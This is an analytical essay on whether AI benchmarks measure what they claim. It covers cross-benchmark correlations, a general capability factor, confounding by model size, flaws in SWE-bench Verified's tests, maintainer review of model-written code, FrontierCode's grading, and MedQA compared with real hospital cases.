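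## If most benchmarks rank models alike, does the corpus matter?

The best reason to doubt that a benchmark's corpus matters much is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Two benchmarks from the same category had a median Spearman correlation of 0.79, and two from different categories had one of 0.68. A model's rank on a coding test therefore tells a reader nearly as much about its rank in mathematics as a second mathematics test would. Desai and colleagues, with a different set of benchmarks, found no gap at all between same-label and different-label capability tests. (Epoch's page once lists its two medians in the opposite order, but Epoch AI's newsletter confirms the figures given here.)

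Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and a model's index rises when it does well on the harder ones. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in the ranking comparison, which is high partly because each benchmark is an input to the index. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used 39 benchmarks, scores predicted from the index alone closely matched the real ones.

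Other researchers have found much the same with *principal component analysis*. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats the process on the variation that is left. If benchmarks tested unrelated abilities, the first component would explain little more than any other. With related methods, one component or factor explains almost 70% of the variation in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models, and 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The figure is 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Psychologists see the same pattern in human intelligence tests and call the shared component *g*, the general factor.

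### Fourteen subjects, one dimension

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, turn the share of each component into a single figure, the *effective dimensionality* of a benchmark:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + *p*<sub>3</sub><sup>2</sup> + …),

where each *p* is the share of the variation that one component explains. If one component explains everything, the result is 1. Two equal components give 2, while a 90/10 split gives 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

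MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, including biology, economics and computer science, and its effective dimensionality by subject is 1.1. The average correlation between two subjects is 0.95, and the correlation between mathematics and physics is 0.99. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.95, the first component would explain (1 + 13 × 0.95) / 14, or 95%, of the variation, and the formula would give 1.10.

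This result counts against the argument that subject shares decide rankings. Changing the mix of subjects can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on some subject, and on MMLU-Pro such cases must be rare or the differences small. A developer could replace half the economics questions with chemistry questions and get nearly the same ranking.

BigCodeBench looks like the opposite case. It is labeled as a test of one skill, practical coding, yet Sha and Zhao report an effective dimensionality of 29 for its 1,140 tasks and 153 models. This figure is not directly comparable with MMLU-Pro's 1.1, because it comes from single tasks and MMLU-Pro's comes from subject averages. MMLU-Pro's figure rises to 6.8 when computed from single questions. Luck in individual answers adds dimensions, and averaging over hundreds of questions cancels most of it. If *T* tasks and *N* models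 produced entirely random results, the effective dimensionality would be about *TN* / (*T* + *N*), or 135 for BigCodeBench. A high value may therefore mean that a benchmark tests many abilities or that its items are noisy.

Sha and Zhao ran two checks to separate these. They shuffled the results at random 100 times, and only eight of BigCodeBench's components were larger than the shuffled data would normally produce. They also split the models into random halves and looked for components that appeared in both. The first did so clearly. The second, which separates models specialized in code from general-purpose ones, did so moderately well, but the rest depended on which models were included. So BigCodeBench probably has two or three dependable dimensions, more than most benchmarks but far fewer than 29.

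The mix of topics hardly affected effective dimensionality, which was about 18 for a sample of 100 tasks that all use pandas, a Python library for data tables, and about 19 for a sample spread over seven libraries. Sha and Zhao conclude that the logic of the tasks matters more than their topics, but they did not measure that logic. They found that library overlap, difficulty and solution length explain 11% of the variation in how strongly tasks correlate. They attribute the other 89% to logic, but it must also contain noise. Their experiment does show that topic labels can be a poor guide to which items separate models.

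### Agreement depends on which models are compared

Epoch itself warns that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations. Its results for the METR Time Horizons benchmark, for example, range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any test would rank in the same order.

A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that differences between generations of models account for a share *B* of the variation on each of two benchmarks, and that both benchmarks space the generations in the same way. If the correlation within a generation is *r*, then

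overall correlation = *B* + (1 − *B*)*r*.

With *B* at 0.7 and *r* at only 0.2, the overall correlation is 0.76, about what Epoch found. But someone choosing a model this month is comparing models from one generation, so the relevant correlation would be 0.2. Nobody knows how much of Epoch's correlation arises this way, but the example shows that the overall correlation can be 0.7 or 0.8 even when benchmarks agree very little about current models.

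The choice of models can even change whether the correlation between two benchmarks is positive or negative. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard was a public table of open models' scores on six benchmarks, and it ran until March 2025. Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.50 between its mathematics test, MATH, and MuSR, the test of reasoning about stories. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64.

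Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the sizes of the models in the two groups. But their own adjustments for size still leave +0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the smaller one, which suggests that most of the reversal comes from some other difference between the groups, perhaps in how developers trained the better-known models.

When two benchmarks disagree like this, no average can represent both well. If two standardized scores have a correlation *ρ*, their equally weighted average has a correlation of √((1 + *ρ*)/2) with each, and any other positive weights lower the correlation with one of them. For *ρ* = −0.64, this means no weighted average can have a correlation above about 0.42 with both. For the two most similar benchmarks on the leaderboard, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), *ρ* is 0.96 and the limit is 0.99.

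### The same order with different scores

Correlations ignore the level of the scores. Suppose three models take two tests that claim to measure the same ability:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 35% |
| C | 85% | 10% |

The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, whether computed from ranks or from scores. But if a hospital needs 80% accuracy, all three models qualify on test 1 and none do on test 2. The benefit of choosing A over C also differs, with 10 fewer errors per hundred questions on test 1 and 50 fewer on test 2.

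Real benchmarks differ by similar amounts. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 15 benchmarks, including five in mathematics. The last column shows each mathematics benchmark's average Kendall's tau with the other four.

| Mathematics benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49% | 87% | 0.70 |
| AMC 22–24 | 16% | 67% | 0.70 |
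| OlympiadBench | 0% | 64% | 0.75 |
| OmniMath | 0% | 62% | 0.76 |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 53% | 0.52 |

The best score among these models is 87% on one set of mathematics problems and 53% on another. The gap is wider between two instruction-following tests, where the best score is 87% on IFEval and 32% on IFBench. The rankings agree moderately well in all these cases, although the wide range of model sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, should make agreement easy.

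Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of benchmark. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and divided the variation among the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, the architecture, the deployment type (for example, whether developers had tuned the model for chat), and combinations of these.

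| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Combinations that include the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Combinations that do not | 12.5% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The 43% reflects differences in average difficulty among the six benchmarks. These differences raise or lower every model's score together, so they have a large effect on scores but none on ranks. The combinations that include the benchmark can change ranks, because they capture cases such as an architecture that does unusually well on one test. They account for 15% of the variation, while differences that carry over to all six benchmarks (the three remaining single influences and the combinations without the benchmark) account for 27%. These proportions are consistent with both a strong general factor and a fair amount of disagreement between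 benchmarks, and the residual could belong to either. Hardy and colleagues advise against reading much into individual combinations, since many contain few models.

The contributor's share is larger than the shares of architecture and deployment type combined. Hardy and colleagues treat the contributor as a proxy for factors the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data and tuning methods. The estimate describes one leaderboard, and the benchmark share would be smaller for a set of benchmarks closer in difficulty.

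### Does the general factor stand for model size?

If larger models do better on everything, benchmarks will rank models alike even when they test different abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compares three ways of inferring capabilities from scores and argues that the general factor in those scores is mostly a proxy for model size.

*Latent factor models* come from psychology. They assume that

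**x** = **Lf** + **e**,

where **x** lists a model's scores, **f** lists its unobserved capabilities, **L** holds the *loadings* (how strongly each benchmark depends on each capability) and **e** is error specific to each benchmark. A benchmark with loadings of 0.8 on reasoning and 0.3 on knowledge, for instance, gives a score of 0.8 × reasoning + 0.3 × knowledge + error. The capabilities have no names at first, and the researcher interprets them from the benchmarks that load on them. Size does not appear in the equation. In Kearns's view, the factor that explains the most variation will therefore tend to absorb it.

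*Observational scaling laws*, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, come from computer science. They treat the first few principal components of the scores as a model's capabilities, **s**, and assume that

**s** ≈ **t** log *c* + **v** and score ≈ 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**β**·**s** + *α*)</sup>),

where *c* is the amount of computation used in training. The numbers in **t** and **v** are the same for all models of one family, and those in **β** and *α* belong to one benchmark. This approach includes scale but leaves no room for benchmark-specific error, because principal component analysis in effect sets **e** to zero. If one benchmark has confusing instructions, their effect ends up in the capability estimates.

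Kearns's *structured capabilities model* keeps the error term and adds size:

**f** = **w** log *n* + **ε** and **x′** = **Lf** + **e**,

where *n* is the number of parameters, **w** is how much each capability grows with size, and **ε** is what size does not explain. The last term is essential, since without it every capability would put the models in order of size. The scores also go through a transformation, which apart from scaling constants is

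*x′* = log((*x* − chance) / (1 − *x*)).

On a two-option task, where guessing gives 50%, a score of 75% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.39. The transformation accounts for scores rising slowly near chance and near 100%.

Kearns fitted the models to 4,395 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. RMSEA measures how badly a model fits the correlations. AIC also accounts for the number of estimated quantities, and its values can be compared only between models fitted to the same data, here the transformed scores. Lower is better for both.

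| Model | Scores | Size included | Shares of the largest factors | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factors | raw | no | 72%, 16% | 0.088 | not comparable |
| Latent factors | transformed | no | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| Structured capabilities | transformed | yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 | 218,743 |

The middle row shows that the dominant 72% factor had already split into three parts once Kearns transformed the scores, before size entered the model. The same three parts remained after size was added, so size did not break up the general factor, although it improved the AIC and so helps to explain the scores. This contradicts Kearns's conclusion that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory.

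A clearer test is to remove the effect of model size from each task's scores directly. This lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so a good deal of the agreement remains. But the number of parameters is a rough measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data, and a better measure might lower the correlation further.

Kearns also tested prediction. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, the procedure was as follows:

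1. Estimate the capabilities from the other 18 tasks.
2. Learn how the held-out task depends on those capabilities, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it.
3. Predict the scores of the top 20%.

The average squared error on the transformed scores was 1.156 for structured capabilities, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (*p* = .637), and about 70% of it comes from one task, in which models work out when a person was free to do something. A task-by-task comparison of the printed errors is more sensitive, but its *p* is still about .18. Scores on other tasks do, however, predict a new task much better than size does, so the shared factor must contain something besides the number of parameters.

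Larger models may be more capable in general, in which case size is a cause of the general factor and not a rival explanation for it. In the same way, years of schooling could raise people's scores in every subject by adding to what they know. But the correlation with size does undermine the claim that agreement between benchmarks validates each of them. Two benchmarks may both rank a model with 70 billion parameters above one with 7 billion even if neither measures the ability it is named for.

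Hardy and colleagues found that a model's size affects its scores mainly through a general ability. Their statistical model predicts the chance of a correct answer from this general ability and a second ability specific to the benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the general ability by 1.05 units and the ability specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52, but changes the other five specific abilities by 0.13 or less. The specific abilities respond more to tuning. Models with a chat template, a sign that their developers trained them to follow instructions, are 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval and 1.03 lower on the one specific to MuSR, although the MuSR estimate varied considerably between samples of questions.

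The benchmark-specific abilities also improve predictions of individual answers. Hardy and colleagues' statistical model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out answers with only a general factor, and 0.95 with the benchmark-specific abilities added. A general factor can therefore dominate the correlations and still leave out information that helps predict whether a model gets a question right.

### Training every model before the test

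Benchmarks might also disagree because some models have had more training relevant to a particular test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same preparation for each benchmark. They first tested 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. Then they trained each model separately on each benchmark's training examples, used a validation set to choose the best of three versions, and tested again.

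| Measure | Tested directly | Trained first |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau between Natural Questions and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Share of variation in the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs. At an average tau of 0.52, two benchmarks put roughly 440 of those pairs in opposite orders, and at 0.76, roughly 220.

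When models were tested directly, the first component explained 70% of the variation, as in the other studies, but two benchmarks still ranked nearly a quarter of the model pairs differently. A dominant component evidently doesn't guarantee that a ranking will hold on another benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that unequal preparation creates much of the disagreement. They rule out one alternative explanation, that training simply made the models alike. Before the extra training, they measured the models' perplexity on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models without instruction tuning, the ranking by perplexity agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (tau 0.78), so the order after training reflects a difference that existed beforehand. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (tau 0.51).

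Zhang and colleagues say that their method compares models' *potential* and that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready to use. Potential matters to someone who plans to train a model on thousands of their own examples. But a person who will use it without further training needs the direct score. Unequal preparation matters to that person, because a model that has had more practice with medical questions may well be the better choice for answering them.

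The experiment also does not show that the corpus is unimportant, because each model was trained and tested on examples from the same benchmark. Kühnel and Fluck's disease recognizers also did well in this kind of in-corpus evaluation, but not on a second corpus. To find out whether potential carries over to another corpus, researchers would have to train the models on one benchmark and test them on another with the same label.

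It is also unclear whether the extra training taught the models the subject matter or the answer format and the habits of the people who wrote the answer key. Training every model on the same format with unrelated content would help separate the two. Zhang and colleagues may have favoured agreement slightly by dropping six benchmarks on which training went wrong, for instance by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Size has more influence on their ranking once preparation is equal, and the first component rises with the computation used to train them.

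### Choosing a shortlist and choosing a winner

Benchmarks agree enough to justify using an index like Epoch's to follow progress over several years, a quick test to separate strong models from weak ones, or one broad benchmark to draw up a shortlist. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the leaderboard's models by general ability instead of average score, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there.

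Benchmark rankings are less reliable for choosing the best model from the shortlist. Only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of Hardy and colleagues' ranking. Their ranking isn't necessarily more correct, because their estimates also have errors and they deliberately left out benchmark-specific skills that a user may want. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks in 10,000 random ways, the leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

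The strongest models also differ from one another in more ways than those just below them. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and computed the effective dimensionality for groups of 500 models. It was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 at the top. They suggest that leading developers have different priorities in training. Epoch's analysis of 39 benchmarks is consistent with this. The main pattern left after removing general capability is one Epoch calls "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The mix of a corpus can therefore matter most when comparing the strongest models, which are the comparisons buyers care about.

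A large general factor does little to ensure that benchmarks agree about a specific skill. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a set of cybersecurity tasks in which one component explains 95% of the variation. Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. Their rankings of the same ten models agreed only weakly, with a tau of 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks also differ in how they extract and score answers, so the content of the questions may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a model that rates vulnerabilities better than another on one benchmark could do worse on the other.

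Correlations between benchmarks don't support claims about the level of performance, such as that a program finds 87% of disease names, because two benchmarks can rank programs identically and still give them different scores. Correlations also cover only what the benchmarks contain. NCBI-Disease has almost no drug-induced disorders, so its agreement with other corpora can't show how programs would rank on those disorders.

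## What do "coding", "medical" and "safety" scores measure?

Two benchmarks can rank models identically even if neither predicts how well a model does real work. Checking whether a benchmark does, which is a question of criterion validity, requires comparing its scores with some outcome outside the test. Researchers have made such comparisons for coding and, on a small scale, for medicine. For safety, they have mostly compared benchmark scores with each other.

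### What SWE-bench Verified contains

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well models write software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an *issue*, a report of a bug or a request for a change, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. The task counts as solved only if the tests for the issue now pass and the project's older tests still pass.

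Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, put its share at 231 of the 500, or 46%. The five largest projects supply more than 80% of the tasks and the five smallest about 8%, according to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

Django makes up a smaller share of the original SWE-bench, with 850 of its 2,294 tasks (37%) by Epoch AI's count. To make the Verified version, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of those tasks and removed the ones with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Django's share is nine percentage points higher in Verified, so improving the tasks seems to have also narrowed the mix of domains.

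The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain report that 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganize existing code. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain attribute this narrowness to how the tasks were collected. SWE-bench includes only accepted changes that also altered the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and the later review removed issues with a vague scope. Real software work often involves vague requests and private codebases that no model has seen in training.

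A score on the benchmark also reflects the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with one scaffold, while Brand and Denain measured 33% with another.

### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

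- *Narrow tests* (35.5% of the audited tasks) require one particular implementation. In a task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- *Wide tests* (18.8%) check for things that the issue did not ask for. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
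- Other flaws account for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. Those 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 tasks outside that group are flawed. Brand and Denain had estimated 5–10% about eight months earlier, after checking 40 of the tasks that five leading systems all failed.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%. Near that level, differences between models' scores may partly depend on whether a model can supply a detail that the issue leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter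 around version 4.1.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the issue. Knowing Django's history helps with work on Django but not with a company's private code. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed".

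Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite error, tests that accept wrong solutions. They had language models write additional tests in two stages. In the first, the models wrote tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never ran. In the second, a model wrote subtly faulty solutions that passed all the tests so far, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 solutions from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

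Whether all 2,184 solutions are wrong depends on what a programmer should have inferred from the issue. In the paper's main example, the issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five solutions handled text passwords correctly but failed when the password was a number, and Yu and colleagues count these as errors. By OpenAI's standard, a test with a numeric password might be too wide, because the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numbers. Yu and colleagues included steps to loosen tests that were tied to one implementation, but language models also did most of that work.

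### Would a maintainer accept the change?

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench Verified with the standard that real open-source projects use, in which *maintainers* review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

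The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR used this figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below their benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, but the adjusted averages imply slightly less, about four in ten.

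The size of the gap is uncertain because the adjustment is based on only 47 human changes. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR leaves out of its confidence intervals. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to solutions that did not fix the bug. Tests cannot detect poor style, so models with equal scores can differ in how acceptable their code is. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had between 60 and 63 passing changes in the review, yet METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than the other two. The benchmark score rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers' acceptance rate barely rose, because many of the newly passing solutions had quality problems.

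METR points out that a human developer would normally revise a change after comments, whereas each model had one attempt. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The three projects did not include Django, which makes up nearly half of the benchmark, so the study didn't directly test that part. However, the models' test scores on the three projects were close to their scores on all 12.

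OpenAI's audit found that most of the hard tasks it examined had flawed tests, which could reject a correct solution. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed some solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one they would have accepted for only a single issue (3.7%). These results can both be true because a model can fail an unfair test with a solution that is also bad.

### Grading what a maintainer would merge

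FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to build maintainers' judgment into the scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote a list of criteria for each task and marked some as *blockers*, which a solution must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

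Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks cover what SWE-bench Verified ignores:

- The model has to write tests of its own. The grader runs these on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the bug.
- Limits on the files and lines changed penalize unnecessary edits.
- A language model judges readability and adherence to the project's conventions.
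- To avoid the problem with `get_annotation`, another language model can adapt the reference tests to the names that the solution uses.

One task is to write a new function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is the same today, but the warning would break if somebody later changed where warnings go. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero.

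Not every maintainer would be so strict. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of changes that their own projects had once merged, and a benchmark that relies on one maintainer's list for each task reflects that person's taste. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro. One of their checks was to have each task's author write deliberately bad solutions that the criteria might accept and good ones that they might wrongly reject. A blind review of models' solutions by other maintainers, as in METR's study, would be stronger evidence of criterion validity.

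According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the second version, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers, and adds security fixes and work on speed. It also puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which covers requirements that the instructions do not state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if a bug occurs in two places and the user mentions only one, the model should fix both. OpenAI treats unstated requirements as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified, while FrontierCode 2.0 includes them on purpose. The difference is whether a programmer could work out the requirement from the code. A programmer could find the second copy of the bug there, but could not infer the name `get_annotation`.

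Cognition tested eight models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
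| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The models rank similarly on both versions, with 24 of the 28 pairs in the same order. But the gap between the best and worst model grew from 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 on version 2.0. A buyer who saw only version 1.1 might have thought SWE-2 was nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra and chosen it for its lower price, but on version 2.0 SWE-2 scores little more than half as much as GPT-6 Astra.

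Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place on the older version to sixth on version 2.0, probably because it is built on Kimi K3, which is weak on version 2.0. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further training, and SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions. This similar gain suggests that the drop did not come from training SWE-2 too closely to the older version.

Tests with fully specified tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4, can also give conflicting results. In one Terminal-Bench 4 task, the model must produce a faster version of a software library, and the instructions list what the library must do, what it can leave out and how much faster it must be. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on Terminal-Bench 4, its predecessor Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two other coding tests, FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE 1.1.

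| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% | 37.7% | 81.5% | 7.6% |

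SWE-2 has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but scores less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Fable 5.1 is second on three of the tests and sixth on DeepSWE. These results don't divide neatly between tests of working code and tests of mergeable code. Although Terminal-Bench 4 and FrontierCode 2.0 grade very different things, both show a wide gap between SWE-2 and GPT-6 Astra that does not appear on the easier tests. Difficulty may explain as much of this gap as the style of grading does.

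### Medical exams and hospital records

Most claims about the medical skill of language models rest on exam questions. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Sixty percent of the papers tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, whose multiple-choice questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient in a short paragraph and asks, for instance, for the most likely diagnosis.

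The exam's makers have refined it over decades by observing how human candidates perform, and other researchers have compared its scores with doctors' later careers. This evidence comes from people, who have usually also learned to take a history and read a chart by the time they can answer the questions. A model may be able to answer them without those skills.

Alaa and colleagues therefore tested MedQA against the records of a large academic hospital. They proceeded as follows:

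1. They took the correct answer to each question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis.
2. They translated it into a code from a standard medical vocabulary.
3. They found ten doctors' notes in which that drug or diagnosis appeared in the section on assessment and treatment.
4. They had seven models make the corresponding decision for each real patient.

They then calculated each model's accuracy on the matched cases, both overall and for questions the model had answered correctly on MedQA. They call the second figure *α*. The last column below shows each model's accuracy on cases matched to questions it got *wrong*, calculated from the other columns as (*r* − *pα*) / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's MedQA accuracy and *r* is its overall accuracy on the real cases. Because the published figures are rounded, these values could be off by a few hundredths.

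| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, exam answer right (*α*) | Real cases, exam answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

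Every model did worse on the real cases than on the exam, and the model with the best exam score only tied for fourth on them. Llama 3, second from last on the exam, came first. (GPT-4 leads on MedQA according to the paper's text, but PMY MedLlama has the higher score in its table.) The correlation between the two sets of scores across the seven models is −0.06, practically zero, though Alaa and colleagues call it modest. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the real notes, the correlation is 0.18.

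Within a single model, the exam is more informative than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They compare *α* with the model's overall accuracy on real cases, which already includes the cases matched to right answers, and conclude that a right exam answer adds little. The last two columns give a better comparison, in which a right exam answer more than doubles the chance of a right decision about a matching patient for four of the seven models. For PMY MedLlama, the chance rises from about 9% to 45%. So MedQA may help to show which conditions a model handles well, even though its total score is a poor guide to choosing a model.

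Seven models are too few to settle the second point, because with so few, a measured correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. Thellmann and colleagues, in their study of translated exams, cite the paper as showing that high benchmark scores do not predict real-world performance, but this experiment cannot establish that. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

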